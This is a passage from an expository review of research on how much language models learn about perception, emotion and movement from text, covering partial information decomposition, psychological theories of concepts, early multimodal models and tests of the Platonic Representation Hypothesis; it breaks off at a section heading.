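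The researchers gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the instructions from a German study of this kind and asked for four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories, as the German researchers had done with people's. Here are two of the categories, as shares of all answers:

| | Emotions and internal states | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|
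| People | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% |

The models also differed from people in which kinds of property they associated with which words. Their best correlation with people, averaged over the four categories, was 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

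The same models then rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to human emotion. The best correlation was 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did better. The two tests used different words, so the researchers also compared the results on the 93 nouns and three categories shared by both. On these, the models reached an average of 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when describing freely.

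Sorting free answers is noisy, which probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers used another language model to sort them, and it agreed with human sorters about 67% of the time, while two of the researchers agreed with each other 69% of the time. The human ceiling avoids this problem because it compares people's answers that a single team had sorted. The original words were also German, while the models worked from English translations. Still, the results hardly changed when people did the sorting instead, and a second experiment with different words and categories and English-speaking participants gave almost the same gap (0.37 against 0.92). Noise also can't easily explain why every model overproduced verbal associations.

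Changing the prompts did not close the gap between the models and people. When the models were asked for 12 properties instead of four, the share describing emotions and internal states was still about half the human share or less. Telling the models to recall personal experiences of the thing made their answers match people's less well. Telling them to write what an ordinary person would think of first improved the match for two of the three models tested, but only up to 0.34. Chatbot training may be partly responsible, since two small models scored somewhat higher before it, although they also overproduced verbal associations.

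In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models written captions and told them to imagine seeing what the captions described. As the models wrote their continuations, their representations of the captions became more similar to an image encoder's representations of the pictures. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish, the model wrote about fried rice, omelette and shrimp when given the instruction, and otherwise about where the dish was popular. Telling the models to imagine hearing the scene likewise made their representations more similar to an audio encoder's. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the similarity, so the details had to suit the scene. The instruction had a small practical benefit, raising a text-only model's accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1% when it answered yes-or-no questions about pictures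 from captions alone.

Together these studies suggest that models have learned a good deal about how people experience things but use only part of it unless the prompt calls for the rest. The same happens with stored facts and with the condition that a car must be at the car wash. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this in two small Gemma models. They used a tool that breaks a model's representations into many features, and some of those features tracked human ratings of the senses, emotion and social life, occasionally better than the model's own ratings did. Strengthening the feature for social life raised the share of social properties in one model's answers by 14.7 percentage points.

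### Movement in newer models

Xu and colleagues suggested that movement was the hardest domain either because people rarely describe how they use their bodies, so text contains little information about it, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body to move. If the first explanation is right, larger models trained on more text might catch up.

They have caught up on the senses. In the rating test that Chlapanis and colleagues ran, the strongest models' ratings for the five sense scales had correlations with people's of well over 0.8. The results for movement look quite different:

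| | Senses (average of five scales) | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |

These results show no sign that newer models have narrowed the gap in movement. But the test has only one scale for movement, which concerns self-motion, and Xu and colleagues' five scales for parts of the body measure something different. It is also hard to believe that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma knows far more about movement than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger models may be interpreting the question differently from the people who answered it, in which case their low scores would reflect that misunderstanding.

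Training a model on human ratings can bring its own ratings much closer to people's. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini this way in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* Before this training, the model's ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though it accepts images. This is another reason not to attribute poor ratings to a lack of images. Training on English ratings raised the model's overall similarity to people across the senses and movement from 0.19 to 0.72.

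Another copy was trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses, with none for parts of the body, but its similarity to people on movement still rose from 0.11 to 0.35. One explanation is that GPT-4o-mini already had some information about movement and learned to express it on a rating scale. Another is that the two kinds of rating are correlated. People tend to use their hands on the things they touch, so a model that learns to rate touch will also get some of the ratings for hands right. Either way, the new information came from people who have bodies, so the improvement doesn't show that ordinary text would have been enough.

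## What it means for words and images to complement each other

Whether text can teach a model about movement, touch or colour depends on how much sensory information also appears in the text. A photograph may repeat information in its caption, show something the caption leaves out, or help to answer a question that neither could answer alone. People call all of these relations "complementary", so the claim that images complement text can mean any of the three. Information theory offers a way to distinguish them.

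### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Let X₁ be a photograph, X₂ its caption and Y the answer to a question. The mutual information I(X₁;Y) is the average number of bits by which seeing the photograph reduces uncertainty about Y.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split what two sources tell about Y into four parts, none of which can be negative. They called this partial information decomposition:

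I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

R is redundant information, which is available from either source alone. U₁ is the information unique to the photograph, and U₂ is the information unique to the caption. S is synergistic information, which is available only from the two together.

Suppose a host tosses a coin to decide whether to put the sugar in a red cup or a blue one. Y is the cup with the sugar, so there is one bit to learn. Here are three ways a photograph and a caption could reveal it:

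| Photograph | Caption | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar visible in the red cup | "The sugar is in the red cup" | 1 | 1 | 1 | R = 1 |
| Sugar visible in the red cup | "Breakfast" | 1 | 0 | 1 | U₁ = 1 |
| Two cups with lids, the red one on the left | "The sugar is in the left cup" | 0 | 0 | 1 | S = 1 |

When the caption names the red cup, the photograph adds no information. Subtracting I(X₂;Y) from the total leaves U₁ + S = 0, so U₁ and S are both zero. Subtracting I(X₁;Y) instead shows that U₂ is also zero, so the whole bit is redundant.

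The caption "Breakfast" gives no information about the cups, so R + U₂ = 0, and R and U₂ are both zero. The photograph's one bit is therefore unique to it.

With the lids on, the host tosses a second coin to decide which cup goes on the left. The photograph shows only which side the red cup is on, and the caption gives only the side the sugar is on. If the two sides match, the sugar is in the red cup; otherwise it is in the blue cup. Either source alone leaves the odds for each cup at 50:50, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero, and the bit is synergistic.

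The split depends on the question. If Y were the meal in the photograph, the caption "Breakfast" would be the informative source. The sources can also be much larger than one photograph and one caption. X₁ could be all the images a model was trained on, X₂ all the text, and Y what bananas usually look like.

#### Why the amounts depend on a definition

The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns. In the sugar examples, requiring that no part be negative is enough to determine the answer, but usually it isn't. Suppose the question asks which cup the sugar is in and whether it is brown or white. A black-and-white photograph shows only that the sugar is in the cup on the left, which everyone knows is the red one, and the caption says only "Brown sugar". Each source gives one bit and together they give two, so the equations require only that S = R. Two unique bits, one from each source,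 would satisfy them, and so would one redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

Intuitively, the two sources share nothing, but Williams and Beer's measure gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. Griffith and Koch (2012) call this result "palpably strange" in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*. For each possible answer, the measure takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide. Here both provide one bit, so the measure counts one bit as redundant even though the two bits are about different things.

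*Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* (Griffith, Chong and colleagues, 2013) proposes a measure that counts information as redundant only if it comes from something both sources determine with certainty. The measure finds two unique bits in the brown sugar example. But if a caption rarely names the wrong cup, and so provides 0.99 bits, the measure finds no redundancy between the caption and a photograph that shows the cup. The equations then give a synergy of −0.99 bits, which has no clear meaning.

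Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from a different principle, that redundant and unique information should depend only on how each source separately relates to the answer. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) adopts their approach but notes that researchers have not generally agreed on a definition. Estimates for current models also vary with the method and the test. Xiu and colleagues found a large synergistic share on two of their four tests, while Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, estimated synergy at below 2% in two LLaVA models.

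One useful quantity is the same under every definition. The gain from adding images to text is

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = U₁ + S.

Comparing a combined model with a text-only one estimates this sum. The comparison can show that images add information, but not whether the images contain it by themselves or only together with words.

#### What redundancy is good for

Redundant information can still be useful when one source is unclear. In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question that misspells "skunks" as "sknuks" and is accompanied by a picture of a skunk. The picture lets a model work out the intended word.

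They had vision-language models caption some of their training pictures and added the captions to the text, so that the text also contained information previously found only in the pictures. Training on the result cut errors caused by misleading visual input by up to 38.3% and made answers up to 16.8% more consistent. On one dataset, their estimate of redundancy more than quadrupled, and their estimate of information unique to the pictures halved. The direction of these changes is plausible, but their sizes are less certain because the measure also takes the smaller of two amounts.

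### Three theories of words and perception

Psychologists were arguing about how words and perception combine long before anyone could train a vision-language model. Three of their positions predict different amounts of redundancy between words and perception. But all three are theories of how the mind stores and uses concepts, so measuring the redundancy isn't enough to choose between them. For example, a mind might store the taste of a lemon as a taste even if it could have learned the same facts from words.

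#### Dual coding

Allan Paivio proposed in 1971 that people have two connected but separate systems, one for words and one for mental images. "Dog" calls up both related words and an image, whereas "justice" mostly calls up other words. The theory therefore predicts that language and images each carry a good deal of unique information about concrete words, but that images add little for abstract ones. The theory also explains why people remember concrete words better than abstract ones. Someone recalling a list of words can retrieve "dog" from either verbal or visual memory, so the two are partly redundant for that task, and one can fail without the word being lost.

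The contrast between concrete and abstract words is less sharp than this. In 1983 Paula Schwanenflugel and Edward Shoben found that people read abstract sentences more slowly than concrete ones, but that the difference disappeared when a helpful context came first. An image code doesn't explain why context should have that effect. Abstract words also aren't mainly verbal, since people in the German study of abstract nouns described them more often with emotions and internal states than with verbal associations. (Paivio's theory can allow for this by placing feelings in the nonverbal system.)

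The prediction for concrete words also has a problem. *Images of the unseen* trained a program to predict a word's visual representation from a vector learned only from text. The program was accurate enough to show that the text vectors contain information about appearance, so some of the information images provide about concrete words is redundant.

#### Perceptual symbols

In 1999 Lawrence Barsalou argued that concepts are made of perception. On this view, understanding "sour" means partly re-enacting the experience of tasting something sour, which he called a simulation. Words help trigger these simulations and have no meaning apart from them. On a strict reading, perception should provide a lot of unique information about physical things and language almost none.

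The main evidence comes from switching between senses. People are faster to confirm that a lemon can be sour after confirming that coffee can be bitter than after confirming that a stereo can be blaring. Switching from hearing to taste seems to slow them down, as it would if they were using the senses to answer.

*Embodied cognition and linguistic comprehension* (2020) objects that such effects show only that understanding language and perceiving are linked. The experiments would give the same results if people first understood "sour" in some other way and then imagined the taste. The strict version also has trouble explaining how people born blind know which colours are alike. By 2008 Barsalou and his colleagues were themselves arguing that people use both word associations and simulations, and that the word associations peak first.

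#### Symbol interdependency

Max Louwerse's symbol interdependency theory holds that words depend on other words as well as on perception, and that language already encodes much of what perception supplies. People can therefore often rely on word associations and turn to perception when they need more detail. If so, R should be large in the decomposition, and the information unique to perception should be mostly fine detail.

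Word order shows how language can encode perception. People respond differently to "attic" printed above "basement" than to "basement" printed above "attic". This could be because they picture a house, or because the two words usually appear in a certain order in text. Louwerse and Patrick Jeuniaux found that both factors predicted response times. The usual word order mattered most when people judged whether two words were related in meaning. The position of the real things mattered most when people judged whether pictures were in the right arrangement.

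*Symbol interdependency in symbolic and embodied cognition* (2011) goes further and argues that language statistics can explain results that others had attributed to simulation. If so, the switching cost would be weak evidence for Barsalou's theory.

### Whether word counts reveal the senses

Louwerse and Connell (2011), in *A Taste of Words*, tested this argument on 423 adjectives, such as "sour" and "blaring", that people had rated for how strongly they experience each property through each of five senses. The researchers took a trillion words of web text and counted how often each pair of adjectives occurred within five words of each other. They then reduced the table of counts to three underlying dimensions, without using the ratings. Each dimension turned out to match one or two senses, so they assigned each adjective to the dimension on which it scored highest:

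| Group | Its adjectives correctly assigned to it | Other adjectives wrongly assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sight or touch | 67% | 17% |
| Hearing | 84% | 10% |
| Smell or taste | 74% | 17% |

Text alone therefore contains a lot of information about which sense an adjective belongs to. But the counts did not separate sight from touch, or smell from taste. Louwerse and Connell treat this as a weakness of language statistics, but point out that it reflects the world, since things people can touch are usually visible and things with a taste usually have a smell. People's ratings for smell and taste had a correlation of 0.78, so there was little difference for the counts to detect. The correlation for sight and touch was only 0.38, so the counts missed a larger difference there.

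The failure may also come from the method, because three dimensions can't pick out five senses. Louwerse and Connell stopped at three because each further dimension explained less than 3% of the variation, but dimensions that explain so little might still have distinguished touch from sight.

The coarse groups made it possible to test whether people simulate the senses or rely on word associations, using data from 24 people who had judged statements like "lemon can be sour". Switching from a statement about sight to one about touch should slow people down if they simulate the senses, but not if they rely on word associations, which put sight and touch in one group. The three-group pattern best explained people's fast responses, and the five-sense pattern best explained the slow ones. This fits the idea that word associations give a quick, rough answer and simulation a slower, more precise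 one. But the two patterns make different predictions only for switches between sight and touch or between smell and taste, so the result depends on those trials.

Priming, in which people recognise a word faster after a related one, provides stronger evidence against Louwerse. People recognise words quickly and with little thought, so word statistics should matter most here if Louwerse is right. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* compared ten measures of how similar two words are. Two were based on people's ratings of their experience, five on word statistics and three on categories. After allowing for the overlap between the measures, the study concluded that similarity of experience is the main driver of priming. The five text-based measures were all older methods, such as word2vec and fastText, so a current language model might explain more of the effect.

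### Early models that combined two sources

Between 2005 and 2014, several groups built models from text and from a second source that stood in for perception, then compared both with human data. Their models were tiny by current standards, but the designs are still useful.

#### Text against lists of features

To find out how much the two sources overlap, Riordan and Jones compared three models built from features that people associate with things and nine built from text statistics in *Redundancy in Perceptual and Linguistic Experience* (2011). They tested whether each model grouped words into sensible categories, and several text models did about as well as the feature models. When trained on speech to children, the text models also matched features based on the senses and movement at capturing what children know about words.

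An earlier study, *Comparing Semantic Space Models Using Child-directed Speech* (Riordan and Jones, 2007), used only 1.8 million words that American caregivers had said to children aged one to four. All 11 text models placed related words closer together than random pairs, but even the best explained less than 10% of the variation in how strongly adults associate one word with another. This small amount of speech was enough for the models to learn broad groupings of words, but not the details of how words are associated.

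Riordan and Jones concluded that language and perception provide largely the same information for forming categories. They also found that models built from text relied on different cues than models built from feature lists. For example, a text model might group a knife with a spoon because people mention both at meals, while a feature model might group them because both are metal and have handles. Two models can therefore score equally even when each has information the other lacks.

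Feature lists also make perception look more redundant than it is, because the people who write them include only what they can put into words and think worth mentioning. The features listed for a trumpet may include "loud" but not the sound itself.

#### Learning from both at once

*Integrating Experiential and Distributional Data to Learn Semantic Representations* (Andrews, Vigliocco and Vinson, 2009) also represents experience with features that speakers had listed, and combines them with text statistics in a single model. The model learns hidden themes, each of which makes certain words likely to occur together and certain features likely to go with them. A theme might link "lion", "zebra" and "savannah" with "has fur" and "runs fast". If the model assigns "cheetah" to the same theme based on the text, it can infer that a cheetah probably has fur, even if nobody listed its features.

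This joint model matched several measures of human word knowledge better than models that learned only from text, only from features, or from both separately. It beat the single-source models, so neither source was wholly redundant with the other. The model that learned from both separately had the same data, so the joint model's advantage over it came from using the links between the sources. What it learned from one source helped it interpret the other. Such links are possible only because the sources overlap.

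#### Images in place of features

Bruni, Tran and Baroni (2014), in *Multimodal Distributional Semantics*, replaced the lists with pictures. Their software looked for small recurring patterns in images, called visual words, and counted how often each one appeared in pictures that people had labelled with a word such as "moon". This gave "moon" a row of counts like the one for "tea" in a table of neighbouring words. They joined these image counts to the text counts. The combined model was better than the text model at matching people's judgements of how related words are, and the images provided some information that the text did not.

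Almost any new features might improve a model, so a fair test of image features compares them with additional text features. *Distributional semantics from text and images* (2011) made this comparison by adding either image features or more text features to the same basic text model. The images helped at least as much as the extra text and captured different aspects of the tasks.

Images helped early models learn colours. In 2012, Bruni's group reported that a text-only model gave the typical colour of coffee as green, crows as white and violins as blue. Ten years later, PaLM learned the typical colours of most objects from text, so text contained enough to work them out, and the older model had failed to extract them. These early results all show that images added something to what a particular model had learned from a particular amount of text, which is weaker evidence than showing that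 the text lacked it.

Images also provide information beyond what objects look like. *You shall know an object by the company it keeps* built a model using data on which objects occur together in scenes, much as text models use which words occur together. The model's groupings matched people's general knowledge about objects, which is often learned through language, better than they matched how the objects look or what people do with them.

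A later paper, *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, measured how well six categories of words separated from each other. The t-value, which is higher for clearer separation, was 4.50 for text, 5.40 for people's ratings of their experience, and 6.30 for the two together. Combining the sources helped, but each one alone produced much of the separation.

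### Whether enough text makes images redundant

One argument is that enough text makes images unnecessary for learning what words mean. People talk about the world, so its regularities show up in language. *What can language models tell us about human cognition* (Connell and Lynott, 2024) gives the example that people often go to the beach in summer and therefore often mention the two together. A better learner with more text can recover more of these regularities, so the information that only images provide shrinks towards zero. The history of colour supports this argument, as do the sensory ratings from the text-only DeepSeek-V3. Some researchers go further and argue that text models and image models come to share one representation of the world.

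As with reporting bias, the argument is strongest for what is typical, such as the usual colour of crows. It is also easiest to support with ratings and similarity judgements. Because people give these in words or numbers, such tests can't detect knowledge that people can't express.

The opposing argument is that some information is never written down, so no amount of text can supply it. Wingfield and Connell note that language statistics cover only the experience that people have talked or written about. Words are also coarser than perception. Japanese speakers use *ashi* for both the foot and the leg, and speakers of every language can tell apart far more colours than they have common words for. Even a long description of a trumpet's sound may not be enough for a reader to recognise it.

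This argument needs facts that are neither stated in the text nor possible to infer from it. Particular scenes certainly involve such facts. Text written before the host set out the lidded cups can't reveal which one is on the left, so a photograph will always add something. The dispute is about general knowledge, such as how a trumpet sounds or how it feels to keep a bicycle upright. If images stopped helping on such questions as text-only models improved, that would favour the first argument. If the gain from images stayed the same size, that would favour the second, provided the wording of the questions didn't give away the answers.

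## Whether text models and image models form the same representations

If language repeats most of what images show, a model trained only on text and a model trained only on images should come to organise the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they increasingly do. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Here the shadows are training data. The argument has four steps:

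1. Photographs and sentences are both projections of one world. A photograph of a snowy hill and a sentence about it record the same scene in different ways.
2. The better a model predicts its data, the more of the world's structure it has to capture.
3. So as models improve, their representations become more alike, whatever data they learned from.
4. So the choice between text and images matters less than it seems. Training on both may mainly let a model learn from fewer examples.

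In support of step 3, Huh and colleagues argue that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so fewer remain suitable as models learn more tasks. They add that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also prove step 3 for a simplified world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A model in this world learns to tell observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough training, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

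PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose snow and sledges each appear in 4% of observations, and appear together in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.16%, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(0.02/0.0016), or about 2.5. Because each event has one picture and one sentence, these percentages are the same in pictures as in sentences. An image model and a text model therefore learn the same similarities.

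Real images and texts do not match one to one. "A dog on a beach" fits countless photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect representations to agree only up to a limit set by the information the two sources share. In effect, the hypothesis is that most useful information appears in both. This seems to hold for colour. When they arranged colours by how often they occur together in a collection of small photographs, the arrangement roughly matched both the one people perceive and the one in text models.

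In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) suggest that agreement like this may reflect the conditions under which people produce all the data, rather than a deeper level of reality. Landau and Keren (2026) add in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar structure doesn't settle what a representation is about.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues froze an image encoder and a language model and trained only a linear layer between them, using captioned pictures. The language model could then caption pictures and answer questions about them. A linear layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so the two models' representations probably had similar structure already. But the layer was trained on pictures paired with words, so it might have learned to match common things one by one without relying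 on similar structure.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues tested step 3 without training anything to connect the models. They took pictures with captions and gave the pictures to an image model and the captions to a text model. For each picture, they found the k other pictures with the closest vectors, and for its caption, the k other captions with the closest vectors. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists, averaged over all the items:

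score = (number of shared neighbours) / k

Suppose k is 3, a picture's neighbours are items a, b and c, and its caption's neighbours are b, c and d. Two of the three match, so this item scores 2/3.

The test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the language and image models. Language models that predicted text better also matched the image models better, as step 3 predicts, but the highest score was only 0.16. This means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the low score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

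Two unrelated models would share some neighbours by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that their expected score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of items. For ten neighbours and 1,024 items that is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is far above chance.

Chance similarity is a bigger problem for measures that compare the overall layout of all the items, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). Larger models have longer vectors, and with few items, long vectors score as somewhat similar by chance on these measures. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so the extra layers make a high score by chance more likely.

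To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. For example, if a measure gives 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

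Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. Much of the apparent convergence in overall layout therefore came from the size of the models. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. They call this narrower version of step 3 the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

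### Searching a larger collection

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection has only a few pictures of cars, any two models that recognise cars will give the same neighbours for each one. With thousands of cars, a picture's nearest neighbours in an image model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while its caption's nearest neighbours in a text model might be captions about the same make.

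*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by searching for each model's nearest neighbours in a larger collection. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs to 0.008 on 15 million pairs from the web. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would give, and any test gets harder with more candidates. The better comparison is with pairs of text models and pairs of image models, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so two models can match closely even on the harder test. In the examples Koepke and colleagues examined, most of the remaining text-image matches were near-copies of the same picture, which they had failed to remove.

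Text-image agreement did hold steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. For 15 million pairs, that means 150,000 neighbours, enough to cover a broad category such as vehicles or food. The original test used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the original test measured agreement on broad categories, and that the neighbour agreement left after Gröger and colleagues' correction is also on broad categories. They found the same pattern when they compared text models with models of video and of sound.

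Researchers tested 55 language models to see whether their representations still agreed more with those of image models as the language models improved, as an earlier study had found. Among models stronger than any in that study, agreement with the image encoder DINOv2 levelled off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rose. It still rose somewhat with scores on HellaSwag, an older common-sense test.

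### Cleaner captions

Part of the levelling off may come from the captions. Many Wikipedia captions name a thing without describing it, so a model that has more knowledge of the world gets little chance to use it. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied to the challenge in November 2026 by repeating the comparison with other captions. They correlated the scores of 21 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with how well the models matched DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2:

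| Captions | Correlation between knowledge and match with DINOv3 |
|---|---|
| Short captions written by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short, noisy captions from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long, detailed captions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The correlation of 0.26 could easily be chance with so few models, but 0.66 is hard to explain that way. Caption length doesn't explain the higher correlation, because the shortened captions gave nearly the same result. Stronger text models therefore match image models better when the captions are clean and describe the picture. Scores on a test of school mathematics, however, had no clear relation to how well a text model matched image models.

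The captions also affected the scores. Agreement between text and image models peaked at 0.143 on the Wikipedia data but exceeded 0.3 on the detailed captions and the COCO captions, which is higher than the agreement between the text and image halves of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures. But two models of the same kind reached about 0.5 even on the Wikipedia data.

The reply restores the trend that step 3 predicts, at least on the coarse test. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours for their main comparisons, so their results don't address the finding that agreement almost disappears in a larger collection.

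### What the models agree on

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, changed pictures and captions to test what the agreement between text models and image models depends on. They measured agreement by how well a linear formula could predict one model's vectors from the other's. Turning the pictures grey or tilting them by 15 degrees made little difference. Removing the objects from a scene reduced the agreement a great deal, and removing the background reduced it less. Scrambling the words of a caption also made the text model's vectors much harder to predict from the image model's.

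Averaging the vectors of several captions for one picture raised the agreement between text and image models, with little further gain after about ten captions. Averaging the vectors of several pictures generated from one caption also helped, up to about seven pictures. Averaging cancels out what is specific to one wording or view, so these gains fit the idea that the models share what many descriptions have in common and differ on the details.

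He and colleagues also found signs that the match extends to finer detail. When people chose between two pictures generated from the same prompt, the pictures they preferred matched the text models' representations of the prompts better. But a preferred picture may simply contain more of what the prompt asked for, and a text model could capture that without representing detail the way an image model does.

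*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that two scenes can have similar text representations but different image representations, or the reverse. In COCO, two sets of captions about a small bird on a branch had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the two pictures had a similarity of −0.06. Two photographs of city buildings had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one set about double-decker buses and the other about a spire at night, had a similarity of only 0.44. The text and image similarities differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of the pairs.

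Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map can align the two kinds of representation, and that larger models won't change this because the difference is in the data. They acknowledge that this rules out an exact match but not the partial match other researchers measured. Their evidence also rests on short captions, and a longer description could distinguish the two birds.

Koepke and colleagues tested how much longer descriptions increase the agreement between text and image models. They had a model write captions of up to 500 words for the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Agreement rose with caption length, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models when measured by representational similarity analysis, but 83–92% when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences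 between items.

Even within a single ImageNet category, when text models were given long captions, their agreement with image models on which items are similar reached 77–85% of the agreement between two image models. So text models can capture part of the similarity order among, for example, different photographs of one breed of dog. Together, the tests support step 3 for broad categories. They don't show a shared representation of detail, because agreement there is still partial and neither stronger models nor longer captions have closed the gap.

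### The same representation up to a rotation

Two models can organise things in the same way using different numbers. Suppose one model has the vectors cat = (1, 0), dog = (0.8, 0.6) and bus = (0, −1), and a second has cat = (0, 1), dog = (−0.6, 0.8) and bus = (1, 0). The second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so the cosine between cat and dog is 0.8 in both. Someone who worked out the rotation from cat and bus could predict the second model's vector for dog.

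Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that image and text models agree in this sense under certain conditions. Their proof covers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are trained to give similar vectors to two inputs that belong together while keeping the vectors spread out overall. If the image model learns from pairs of photographs of the same scene and the text model learns from pairs of descriptions of the same scene, their representations end up the same except for a rotation. The proof assumes that every photograph and caption fully identifies its scene, but real captions don't.

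Language models learn from a different kind of pair, the beginning of a document and its continuation. These share an author's style and wording as well as a subject, so Balestriero and LeCun expect part of the representation to go to features that pictures don't have. In an experiment with identical captions and networks of the same size, a text JEPA scored 0.062 when compared with a separately trained image model, and a next-token model scored 0.042. Chance was 0.010. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same picture in a row raised its score only to 0.043, so the extra information alone didn't help it much.

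A larger version with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that accompany 940 million web images, scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on the Wikipedia test. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with about 660 times as many parameters, scored 0.154. This counts against a simple reading of step 2, in which size and more data bring representations together.

It is poor evidence about ordinary text, however. A vision-language model wrote two of the three texts for each image from the image itself, and the training depended on knowing which texts described the same image. Images therefore shaped what the trained model learned, even though it never received one. The score also comes from the coarse test with 1,024 pairs.

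#### Moving a word from one model to another

Similarity scores can't show whether a model uses the structure it shares with another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), Murphy and Brostow tested this by moving words between models. For each word, they calculated the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images.

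Researchers subtracted a text model's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", then applied a rotation that had been fitted on other words. When they added the result to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog and asked what was in the picture, Qwen3-VL answered "elephant". They also tested pictures of two dogs side by side, adding the vector to only one half. Qwen3-VL reported the new animal or object in that half alone in 92% of tests, averaged over the four models that supplied the vectors, one of which had also been trained on images. A rotation fitted to shuffled words never worked.

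The shared structure can therefore change a model's output, and it extends to words that weren't used to fit the rotation. Some of it is simple enough for GloVe, an older method based on word counts, to capture. On whole pictures, rotated GloVe vectors worked 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the language models' vectors.

Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures and text together, so its image representations were already suited to predicting words. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers that had never processed text. The language models' rotated vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and vectors moved from the classifiers to the language models had 20%. About two-thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories, as expected if the models' representations of broad categories are more alike than their representations of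 particular kinds.

Even these classifiers had some help from language, because people chose and named the categories they trained on. Murphy and Brostow found no agreement of this kind between language models and DINOv2 or DINOv3, which learned without labels, although the models' representations do agree on the neighbour test.

### Asking a text model to see

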